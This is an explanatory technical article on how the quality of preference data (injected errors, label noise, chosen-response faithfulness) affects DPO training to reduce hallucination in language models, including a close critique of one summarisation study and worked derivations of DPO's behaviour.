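# How the quality of preference data affects training language models to hallucinate less

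## What is preference training against hallucination, and what does data quality mean here?

A large language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it learned from a very large body of writing. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. Researchers say a model hallucinates when its output contains something that its source does not support or that is false about the world. Preference training is one way to reduce hallucination. Developers take pairs of responses to the same request, one sound and one hallucinated, and adjust the model to make the sound one more probable relative to the other. The most common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the model on the pairs without a separate scoring model, so the model can learn flaws in the pairs directly.

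### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Much of the vocabulary for hallucination comes from summarisation, where there is a source text to check against. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the two standard kinds of error with an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the FDA rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. A summary adding that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination, because the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

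A model's output is faithful if it agrees with the source text, and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, whether or not the model had a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary added that the election was in 2016, which was correct but unfaithful because the article never mentions the year. Such correct additions were rare. Annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries that four systems wrote for 500 articles, and even for the best system, over 90% of the hallucinations were erroneous. Those rates are for the small models of 2020, but the distinction still matters when building training data, because data that teach faithfulness should penalise the added "2016", while data that teach factuality should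 not.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for separating hallucination from factuality entirely, and they redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. If that data ends in September 2023 and the model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, the answer is out of date but, by their definition, not hallucinated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would include the Tokyo answer. Work on preference training mostly uses the word more broadly, for false claims in some papers and unsupported claims in others.

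### Why imitation gives no direct signal

After the initial training on raw text, developers usually train the model to imitate example responses. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to that response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. Lowering the loss means making the examples more probable.

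That formula contains no wrong responses. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central limitation of SFT, which reinforces good demonstrations but cannot directly make fluent errors less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so making the faithful Ebola summary more likely must make something else less likely. But the loss does not single out the version with "rejected" in place of "approved", and because the two versions share nearly every word, some of the changes that make the faithful one more likely will do the same for the wrong one.

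Imitation training can even favour the less truthful of two models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high if the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, will probably have a much lower loss.

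### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, a chosen one marked as better and a rejected one marked as worse. The rejected response serves as a negative example. A human annotator or an automatic checker may label the responses, or the labels may follow from how someone made the pair. For instance, someone may plant a false date in a correct summary and mark the altered copy as rejected.

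The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people favour, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is dispensable. They assumed, as RLHF commonly does, that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between two hidden scores (the Bradley-Terry model). Under that assumption one can train the language model on the pairs directly, with the loss

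$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{c(y_w)}{c(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad c(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner"), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began, normally the SFT model. The quantity $c(y)$ is the factor by which the probability of a response $y$ has changed since then. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and beta ($\beta$) controls how far the trained model may move from the reference model.

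A smaller beta lets the model move further from its starting point before additional movement stops reducing the loss by much. At the start of training, the two models are identical, $c$ equals 1 for both responses, and the loss on any pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, so the ratio between them grows fourfold. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.63, and the ratio would have to grow 1,024-fold for the loss to reach 0.41.

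A training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The probabilities may not move this way, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied training runs in which the gap widened as intended but both probabilities fell, and the freed probability went to responses outside the pair.

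### From general preferences to factual ones

DPO began as a general method for training on human preferences. About six months later, Tian and colleagues applied it to hallucination. Their main obstacle was the cost of labels. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per model-written biography, and checking 505 of them had cost about $2,000. So they automated the labelling. For each of 355 well-known people, they sampled ten short biographies from Llama-1-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. For each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the chosen response. A second version needed no reference text. Instead of checking Wikipedia, they had the model answer a question about each claim 20 times and measured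 how consistent its answers were.

In the Wikipedia version, a Llama-2 model of the same size made 5.19 false claims per biography after SFT and 2.00 after DPO, while its correct claims rose from 12.19 to 17.06. The biographies were of people held out from training. Later work has applied the approach to summarisation, as in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), and to models that describe images.

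Preference training in general has a less certain record. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF and DPO among the techniques that reduce some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of RLHF as still under debate. One likely reason is that ordinary preference data rank responses by overall appeal, whereas Tian and colleagues ranked them only by factual accuracy.

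### Four meanings of "data quality"

Data quality covers at least four properties, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another. Papers in this area often treat them as a single property.

The most obvious aspect of data quality is how correct the chosen response is. DPO trains the model to favour the chosen response, including any errors in it, and human-written responses can have errors too. When annotators working for Maynez and colleagues examined the summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, they found that 76.9% contained content the article did not support. The additions were presumably true, since the journalists knew more than they had put in the article. But using such summaries as chosen responses trains the model to add information that is not in its source.

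In other papers, data quality means the kind and amount of error in the rejected response. Developers often create these errors by hallucination injection, which means deliberately adding false or unsupported content to a correct response. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a framework for training small models to summarise faithfully, creates intrinsic errors by replacing names and other entities with false ones. It creates extrinsic errors by rewriting one or more sentences to include ungrounded information. The paper finds that DPO is sensitive to data quality, which here means the mix and amount of these errors, since the correct summaries stay the same. *DA-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, also considers the difficulty of each pair. It gives less weight to easy pairs, which otherwise encourage overfitting.

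Preference data can also contain label noise, meaning pairs in which the worse response is labelled as the better one. In an example from Chaduvula and colleagues, annotators comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia may pick a confident, embellished answer naming Sydney over a bare "Canberra", and DPO then trains the model towards Sydney. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also reports that annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, and separates whether the responses are ranked correctly from how good either one is. This separation is sensible because two poor summaries can be ranked correctly, and swapping the labels on a perfect pair ruins it even though the text stays the same.

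Finally, data quality depends on how well the responses fit the model being trained. A chosen response may be true and correctly labelled but still assert facts that the model never learned, in a style that it would never produce. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, names this mismatch between a model's capabilities and what alignment data require of it as a source of hallucination. A common remedy is on-policy data, which the model being trained writes itself; *HII-DPO* (2026) obtains both the chosen and the rejected response this way. How much this matters is less clear. Tian and colleagues used biographies written by Llama-1 to train both Llama-1 and Llama-2, and both models improved even though Llama-2 had not written the biographies.

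Mixing up these meanings produces apparent contradictions. For example, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the overall quality of the rejected responses and concluded that it may matter rather little. Lakara and colleagues also changed only the rejected responses, but they varied which falsehoods the responses contained and found that this affected the outcome.

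### How researchers score hallucination

Word overlap with a reference summary, long the standard way to grade summarisation, is a poor measure of faithfulness because replacing "approved" with "rejected" changes only one word. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE, the best-known overlap measure, had a correlation of at most 0.20 with human judgments of faithfulness. A classifier that tests whether the source implies the summary reached 0.43.

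The usual replacement is the share of supported statements. A program splits the response into single statements, checks each one against a source, and divides the number supported by the total. A model can raise this score by writing less. Lakara and colleagues found that very short summaries score high, so they average the share with a rating for completeness. Tian and colleagues also report the raw counts, which is more informative. When they trained Llama-2 on pairs ranked by model confidence, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 0.70 to 0.85, but the number of correct claims fell from 12.19 to 11.31.

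Researchers still use human annotators to check automatic scores. Maynez and colleagues had three people mark the unfaithful words in each summary and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Tian and colleagues, who trained and tested with the same automatic checker, hired people to count the facts and errors in a sample of responses. For biographies, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.85 by the human count and from 0.67 to 0.92 by the automatic one, so the checker overestimated accuracy but measured nearly the same gain.

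A language model can also judge the whole response. Chaduvula and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini rate each response for factuality from 0 to 10 and define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that score below 5. This is inexpensive, but the same model also labelled their training data as factual or hallucinated, so any kind of error it misses affects both the training and the test.

Different kinds of hallucination scores can't be converted into one another. If ten responses each contain ten statements, one of them false, then 90% of the statements are supported, but 100% of the responses contain an error. If the judge gives each response a 7, the hallucination rate as Chaduvula and colleagues define it is zero.

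## What happens when more hallucination is injected into the data?

Lakara and two colleagues at JPMorgan Chase ran the most direct test. They added increasing amounts of false or unsupported content to the rejected summaries, trained the same small model on each version of the data, and scored how faithful the model's summaries were. A moderate amount worked best, with a faithfulness score of 0.77 out of 1. A heavy amount lowered the score to 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 reported for no injection. They conclude that the success of DPO depends heavily on data quality, and suggest that heavy injection teaches the model a writing style instead of faithfulness. The scores differ by about as much as chance could produce, so the experiment is weak evidence for either idea, though both are plausible.

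### How the generator makes a rejected summary

Each training example starts as an article with a reference summary, the "ground truth". The generator adds hallucinations to a copy of that summary, and the copy becomes the rejected response. The chosen summary stays the same at every injection level, although Lakara and colleagues describe their method as injecting hallucination into the ground truth. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of hallucinations in chosen responses.

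The generator first adds intrinsic errors. SpaCy, an open-source program for analysing text, finds the named entities in the summary, such as people, places and dates. The generator then prompts a language model to give "a close but different value" for each one and swaps the new values in, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged.

It then adds extrinsic errors to the altered summary by having Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rewrite some of the sentences. The prompt requires the original meaning to be kept but allows added "relevant details or insights that align with the original intent". The model receives only the sentence, not the article, so it has to make up whatever it adds. It rewrites one sentence at the low level and 50% to 100% of the sentences at the high level.

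Suppose a summary reads, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Doctors had tested it in Guinea." The entity swap might change 2019 to 2017 and Guinea to Ghana. At the low level, Llama might then rewrite the last sentence as "Medical teams had carried out trials in Ghana, where local health workers played a vital part." At the high level, it might rewrite both sentences this way.

The rewriting prompt doesn't require Llama to write anything false, so Llama may only reword a sentence, adding nothing or adding something the article supports. Lakara and colleagues write that they made sure every rejected summary contains a hallucination, and the entity swap would normally provide one. But the swap happens at both levels, so high-level summaries contain more rewording than low-level ones and probably more unsupported content, though nobody measured how much more.

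The two levels may also be more similar than they sound. The paper includes two summaries written by its trained models, one three sentences long and the other five. If the reference summaries are about as long, rewriting even one sentence changes a fifth to a third of the text.

### Faithfulness at each injection level

The comparison used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. Lakara and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the data, with beta set to 0.5, and kept the version that scored highest on a validation set. GPT-4o checked each statement against the article, and the faithfulness score is the share it found supported.

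| Content of the rejected summaries | Faithfulness after training |
|---|---|
| No injected errors | 0.73 |
| False entities only | 0.71 |
| False entities, low rewriting | 0.77 |
| False entities, high rewriting | 0.71 |
| False entities, low and high rewriting | 0.74 |

The result without injection can't come from an ordinary DPO run. If the rejected summary is identical to the chosen one, the ratio $c(y_w)/c(y_l)$ is always 1, so the loss stays at 0.69 and training doesn't change the model. The SFT model scores 0.73 in the paper's main results, so the first row probably reports that model's score.

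The score rose and then fell as more hallucination was injected. Rewriting one sentence on top of the entity swap scored 0.06 higher than the lightest treatment, false entities alone, but rewriting most of the sentences brought the score back down to exactly the same level. If the pattern is real, too little injected error can lower a model's score as well as too much. The source of the gain is unclear because no run used rewriting without false entities, so the rewritten sentence may have been enough by itself.

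The score of 0.74 for low and high rewriting together is hard to interpret because Lakara and colleagues do not say how they combined the two. Each article may have had several rejected summaries, or some articles may have had a lightly rewritten one and others a heavily rewritten one. Two of their other runs, which used three rejected summaries per article, also scored 0.74, so the table may repeat one of those results. The score would also fit a mixture across articles, since it lies midway between 0.77 and 0.71.

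There is a similar doubt about the best score. According to the paper's general description, the generator randomly chooses how much of each summary to rewrite, from one sentence to the whole text. The standard training data would then be a mixture of low and high rewriting. Yet the standard DPO run and the low-rewriting run both score 0.77, so they may be the same run.

### How much of the difference is chance?

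Lakara and colleagues give no error margins for the injection scores, but an appendix lists the standard DPO score as 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.04. They do not say what the deviation measures. It is probably not variation between individual summaries, because their scores would differ far more than the SFT score's standard deviation of 0.00 suggests. Variation between repeated training or scoring runs is more likely.

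If 0.04 is the variation between training runs and each DPO score in the table comes from one run, the best and worst of four runs of the same recipe would differ by about 0.08 on average. The best and worst of the four recipes in the table differ by 0.06. Even if each score were an average of three runs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.05.

DPO's advantage over SFT is no more certain. The main results give 0.72 for the original model and 0.73 for SFT, but the appendix table, described as the complete version of the same table, gives 0.74 and 0.75. With the appendix figures, DPO's gain over SFT falls from 0.04 to 0.02, which is half a standard deviation. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

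Other parts of the set-up seem to have affected the score much more than injection did. To choose beta, Lakara and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of the data, using seven values from 0.2 to 0.8. The scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651, with 0.5 and 0.8 tied for the best. But in the main results, the same model scored 0.81 before any training and 0.86 after DPO. Training on less data might explain a smaller gain, but not a score well below the untrained model's. One possible reason is a different test set.

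The scoring method itself has better support. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had people mark the hallucinated words in nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. Lakara and colleagues ran their scorer on summaries from that collection. The 651 summaries without marked hallucinations averaged 0.97, and the 185 with them averaged 0.81. The 0.06 improvement would be substantial next to that difference of 0.16 if it were real, but the experiment cannot show whether it is.

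Repeating the work would be difficult because the paper never identifies the articles and summaries used for DPO. Its datasets section covers only the data for a separate hallucination detector, which came from the collection by Niu and colleagues. The DPO data may have come from CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used set of news articles with human-written summaries. The prompt for the GPT-4o judge describes a text from a news article and a summary by a human expert, and one of the two sample articles credits a CNN journalist at the end. The collection by Niu and colleagues also uses CNN/Daily Mail articles, but language models wrote its summaries, so it fits the judge's prompt less well.

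Without the dataset's name, the experiment is harder to replicate, and readers can't check whether the reference summaries were faithful to their sources. Reference summaries can contain unsupported additions, as Maynez and colleagues found in those from the BBC. If the ones used here did too, even the unaltered chosen responses were not fully faithful.

Lakara and colleagues submitted the paper on 12 December 2025. In January 2026, its public record listed one version and no journal or conference. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

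### One rejected summary or three

Lakara and colleagues also tested whether the model learns more from three rejected summaries per article than from one. They rewrote one sentence in the first, half the sentences in the second and all of them in the third. Every method ranked the chosen summary above all three but did not rank the rejected ones against each other.

The simplest method, Sep-DPO, keeps the ordinary loss and turns each article into three pairs that share a chosen summary, which triples the size of the dataset. Add-DPO puts all three rejected summaries into a single comparison. In the notation of the DPO loss, with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ as the rejected summaries, its loss is

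$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Add}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log c(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \log c(y_i)\right)\right]$$

The paper describes the sum as an average, but the formula divides three terms by four. As a result, if the model makes all four summaries more probable by the same factor, the Add-DPO loss falls, while the ordinary DPO loss does not change. Since the four summaries share many words, the model can easily lower the loss this way without learning to tell faithful summaries from hallucinated ones. If the code follows the printed formula, Add-DPO is partly a form of imitation training, and its score is a poor measure of the value of extra rejected summaries.

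PL-DPO takes its name from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to many. It treats the four summaries as a contest that the chosen one should win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{c(y_w)^{\beta}}{c(y_w)^{\beta} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} c(y_i)^{\beta}}\right]$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss when there is one rejected summary. When there are three, training pushes hardest against the rejected summary whose probability has risen the most, or fallen the least, relative to the reference model.

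The half-billion-parameter model scored 0.77 when trained with a single rejected summary per example, compared with 0.74 for Sep-DPO and Add-DPO and 0.73 for PL-DPO, which all use several. Lakara and colleagues conclude that fewer rejected summaries work better, because extra ones add noise and blur the distinction between faithful and hallucinated text.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of summaries, because two of the three rejected summaries are heavily rewritten. Heavy rewriting alone scored only 0.71, so it could entirely explain the lower scores. A fair test would use three rejected summaries with one rewritten sentence each.

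The result also depends on the measure. Sep-DPO scored only slightly lower than ordinary DPO on the paper's main measure, the average of faithfulness and completeness (0.64 against 0.65), and its summaries were slightly more complete (2.69 out of 5 against 2.66).

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling language models, also found that adding DPO data by repeating prompts does not necessarily help. But *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which covers models that take both images and text, reports that using several rejected examples per prompt substantially reduces hallucination. That method selects examples with different kinds of errors. Three copies of one summary, with increasing amounts of hallucination injected in the same way, vary much less, so the two findings are compatible.

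### Larger models gain less

Lakara and colleagues repeated the training on larger Qwen2.5 models, keeping to one family so that size would be the main difference. The faithfulness scores in their main results were:

| Parameters | Original model | SFT | DPO | Add-DPO | PL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
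| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not run | not run |

DPO's advantage over SFT in faithfulness shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 and then disappears as the models get larger. At 3 billion parameters, SFT scores slightly higher on completeness (3.52 against 3.43) and relevance (4.22 against 4.09). Lakara and colleagues infer that DPO is most useful for making small models more faithful, with diminishing returns in larger ones.

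A simpler explanation is that the larger models had little hallucination left to correct. Summaries that human annotators considered free of hallucination averaged 0.97 on this scorer, which makes 0.97 a rough ceiling. The smallest SFT model scored 0.24 below that ceiling, and DPO raised its score by 0.04. The next smallest scored 0.13 below, and DPO raised its score by 0.02. Both gains are about a sixth of the gap. At 3 billion parameters, a sixth of the gap would be less than 0.01, too little to show in scores rounded to two decimals. Based on these scores, DPO may work equally well at every model size.

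Results on harder material suggest the same. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to two Llama 2 models that summarised BBC articles, and measured faithfulness with AlignScore, an automatic measure reported out of 100. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 56.3 after SFT to 65.1, and the 13-billion-parameter model from 56.5 to 66.0. Both had plenty of errors left to fix after SFT, and the larger one gained slightly more. Tian and colleagues had also obtained large gains on biographies with 7-billion-parameter models.

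In these results, model size matters far more than injection level when choosing a summariser. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.91 with no additional training, well above the smallest model's best score. In a test on 100 articles after training, 76 of the smallest model's summaries scored below 0.9, compared with 31 of the 3-billion-parameter model's.

### Does heavy rewriting teach style?

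Lakara and colleagues attribute the drop at high injection to differences in style between the paired summaries. If the rejected summary keeps the wording of the original, the false details are almost the only difference the model can learn from. If Llama has rewritten every sentence, the two summaries also differ in style, and the model can learn to prefer the style of the reference summaries without becoming more faithful.

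The DPO loss allows this because it depends on the total gap between the two responses, not on which words produce it. Suppose the summaries differ in 50 words of phrasing and 3 false entities. If training shifts the odds by 10% towards the original at each of the 50 words, the overall ratio grows about 117-fold and, with beta at 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.09. To get the same result from the three entities alone, training would have to shift the odds almost fivefold at each one. Small changes in phrasing are probably easier to learn, and *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference tuning amplified style more than content.

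But the paper doesn't measure what style the model learned. If the explanation were right, training on heavily rewritten summaries should bring the model's wording closer to the reference summaries. The paper reports only faithfulness for the injection test, but it gives word-overlap scores for the runs with three rejected summaries, which also included heavy rewriting. The ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared single words, show no clear pattern. Sep-DPO and PL-DPO scored 0.45, ordinary DPO 0.44 and Add-DPO 0.43.

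The explanation also accounts for only half of the result. The pairs with false entities alone contained no difference in style for the model to learn, yet training on them also ended at 0.71. Some other mechanism, or chance, must explain that score.

Duong and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the results at both extremes. When they varied the amount of error in rejected responses, too little made the model's writing degenerate into repetition, while too much left the model at about its SFT level because the pairs were too easy to tell apart. How hard the errors are to spot may also matter. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful training examples for code completion had planted errors that some, but not all, automatic judges missed.

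An experiment would have to vary style and the amount of error independently to separate their effects. Researchers could make four rejected versions of each reference summary, combining few or many false statements with either the original wording or a complete rewrite, and train a separate model on each version. If style is the problem, models trained on the rewritten versions should do badly even with few errors, and many errors in the original wording should do no harm. If many errors make the pairs too easy, models trained on them should do badly with either wording. A person would have to check the false statements, since the rewriting prompt does not guarantee that it will produce any.

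It would also help to have Llama rewrite the chosen summary, with instructions to add nothing, so that both summaries in a pair share a style. If heavy injection then worked as well as light injection, the difference in style was probably why it had done worse. A more direct test would be to measure how much training raised the probability of a false summary in the original style and a faithful one in the rewritten style, relative to the reference model. If the model had learned style, the probability of the false summary would have risen more.

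With a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, researchers would need seven or eight runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06. That comes to about 30 runs of a half-billion-parameter model, which most research groups could easily afford.

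## Why does DPO follow its data so closely?

Lakara and colleagues' experiment is too noisy to show how strongly DPO depends on its data, but the dependence is clearer from the loss function. As *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out, preference data affect DPO only through the margins between chosen and rejected responses. The loss has no term for whether a response is true or agrees with a source text.

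### How hard each pair pushes

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each step. Rafailov and colleagues derived it for DPO. In the notation used earlier, one pair contributes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\left(c(y_w)/c(y_l)\right)^{\beta}}$$

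The two terms in the bracket raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the pair affects the update.

At the start of training, $c$ is 1 for both responses, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. This includes pairs where the model already strongly favoured the chosen response, because $w$ depends only on how far the model has moved since training began. With beta at 0.5, the weight falls to a third once the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown fourfold, and rises to two thirds if those odds have shrunk to a quarter of their starting value. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the method can make the model's writing degenerate.

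The weighting helps when the labels are right, because training then concentrates on what the model has yet to learn. But it also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs as training proceeds. As the model learns from correct pairs to favour faithful text, it moves further from the labels that mark a hallucinated response as chosen, and the weight of those pairs grows. If the odds of faithful over hallucinated text have risen 16-fold throughout the dataset, a correct pair has a weight of 0.2 and a mislabelled one 0.8, so one mislabelled pair has as much weight as four correct ones. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that nearly identical pairs may receive unusually strong updates.

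### Random label errors

These opposing pushes determine where training settles. Imagine that every pair contains one faithful and one hallucinated response, and that a share $e$ of the labels are wrong at random. Let $R$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of faithful over hallucinated text. Each correct pair has weight $1/(1+R^\beta)$, and each wrong one has weight $R^\beta/(1+R^\beta)$. The pushes cancel when $(1-e) = e\,R^\beta$, which gives

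$$R = \left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With beta at 0.5, $R$ is $9^2$, or 81, when 10% of the labels are wrong, but only about 5.4 when 30% are wrong. If a model hallucinates 30% of the time, its odds of giving a faithful answer start at 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 81 lowers the hallucination rate to about 0.5%, while multiplying them by 5.4 lowers it to about 7%.

So random errors weaken what the model learns without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. In theory, a smaller beta reduces their effect further. Pan and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.03 to 0.1, and at 0.1 the odds would grow about 4,800-fold even with 30% of the labels wrong. Real training usually stops long before the odds grow that much, and the calculation ignores that a large network can memorise individual wrong labels.

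Systematic errors are more dangerous. If annotators prefer a confident falsehood 60% of the time on some kind of question, $e$ is 0.6 there and $R$ falls to 0.44. The hallucination rate on those questions would rise from 30% to about 49%, even if the labels on other questions were accurate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which proposes a correction for noise, assumes a fixed error rate below one half.

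### Where training would end

Pan and colleagues derived a more general result, which covers any mixture of good and bad responses on either side. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often a response appears as the chosen one for a prompt, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

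The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", so we get the left-hand side by computing the right-hand side for every response and rescaling the results to sum to one. A response gains if it appears more often among the chosen than among the rejected, and a small beta exaggerates the difference. The result assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. It doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose.

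To see what this implies for hallucination, treat all faithful responses as one outcome and all hallucinated responses as another. Take a reference model that hallucinates 30% of the time, with beta at 0.5, so the exponent is 2. If 40% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones are hallucinated, then 60% of the chosen and 40% of the rejected are faithful. The faithful outcome gets $0.7 \times (0.6/0.4)^2 = 1.575$ and the hallucinated one gets $0.3 \times (0.4/0.6)^2 = 0.133$. Dividing 0.133 by the total of 1.708 gives a new hallucination rate of about 8%. The same steps for other mixtures give:

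| Hallucinated among chosen | Hallucinated among rejected | Faithful, before rescaling | Hallucinated, before rescaling | Hallucination rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.7 × 9² = 56.7 | 0.3 × (1/9)² = 0.004 | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.7 × 1.5² = 1.575 | 0.3 × (2/3)² = 0.133 | about 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.7 × 4² = 11.2 | 0.3 × (2/3)² = 0.133 | about 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.7 × (2/3)² = 0.311 | 0.3 × 1.5² = 0.675 | about 68% |

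In the third row, most of the chosen responses are hallucinated, but the hallucination rate still falls to about 1% because the rejected responses are hallucinated even more often. The last row has the same chosen responses, but the rate more than doubles. In this idealised setting, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses determines the outcome, although the chosen responses mattered more in Pan and colleagues' own experiments.

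With beta at 0.1 instead of 0.5, a modest imbalance in the data would almost completely determine whether the model hallucinates. The 40% and 60% mixture would reduce hallucination to about 0.01%, and swapping the two sides would raise it to over 99.9%.

The independence assumption fails for pairs made by hallucination injection, since the rejected response is an altered copy of the chosen one. In the first row, with independent draws, 81% of the pairs have a faithful chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one, and 1% have the reverse. The other 18% have two responses of the same kind and provide no information about the difference. The useful pairs therefore favour faithfulness by 81 to 1. If every pair instead contains one response of each kind, 90% favour faithfulness and 10% favour hallucination, or only 9 to 1. The final hallucination rate is then about 0.5%, the same as in the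 earlier example with 10% of the labels wrong. For the 40% and 60% mixture, the final rate is 16% instead of 8%.

When injection works as intended, the chosen response is never the less faithful one. The loss then has no minimum at any finite ratio and keeps falling as the model widens the gap. In this case, the theory predicts the same result for every amount of injected error that Lakara and colleagues tried, because all the hallucinations are in the rejected responses whatever the amount. If the amount does matter, the reason must be how a network learns from a limited number of pairs.

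### Why a real network departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted separately. Pan and colleagues prove that, on this assumption, a training step does nothing to raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. Such a model would learn nothing about new prompts. But Tian and colleagues' models made fewer errors about people who were absent from the training set, so real models do learn something that applies to new prompts.

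A network stores what it learns in shared parameters, so changing the probability of one response changes many others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed this on 64 prompts. Training on a pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. When the model trained on many pairs together, updates from one pair interfered with related responses in others.

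The two-outcome example above assumes that training multiplies the odds of every faithful response by the same factor. A real network may instead satisfy the training pairs by learning something narrower, such as avoiding the particular names that appeared in rejected summaries, or something only loosely related to faithfulness, such as preferring shorter sentences.

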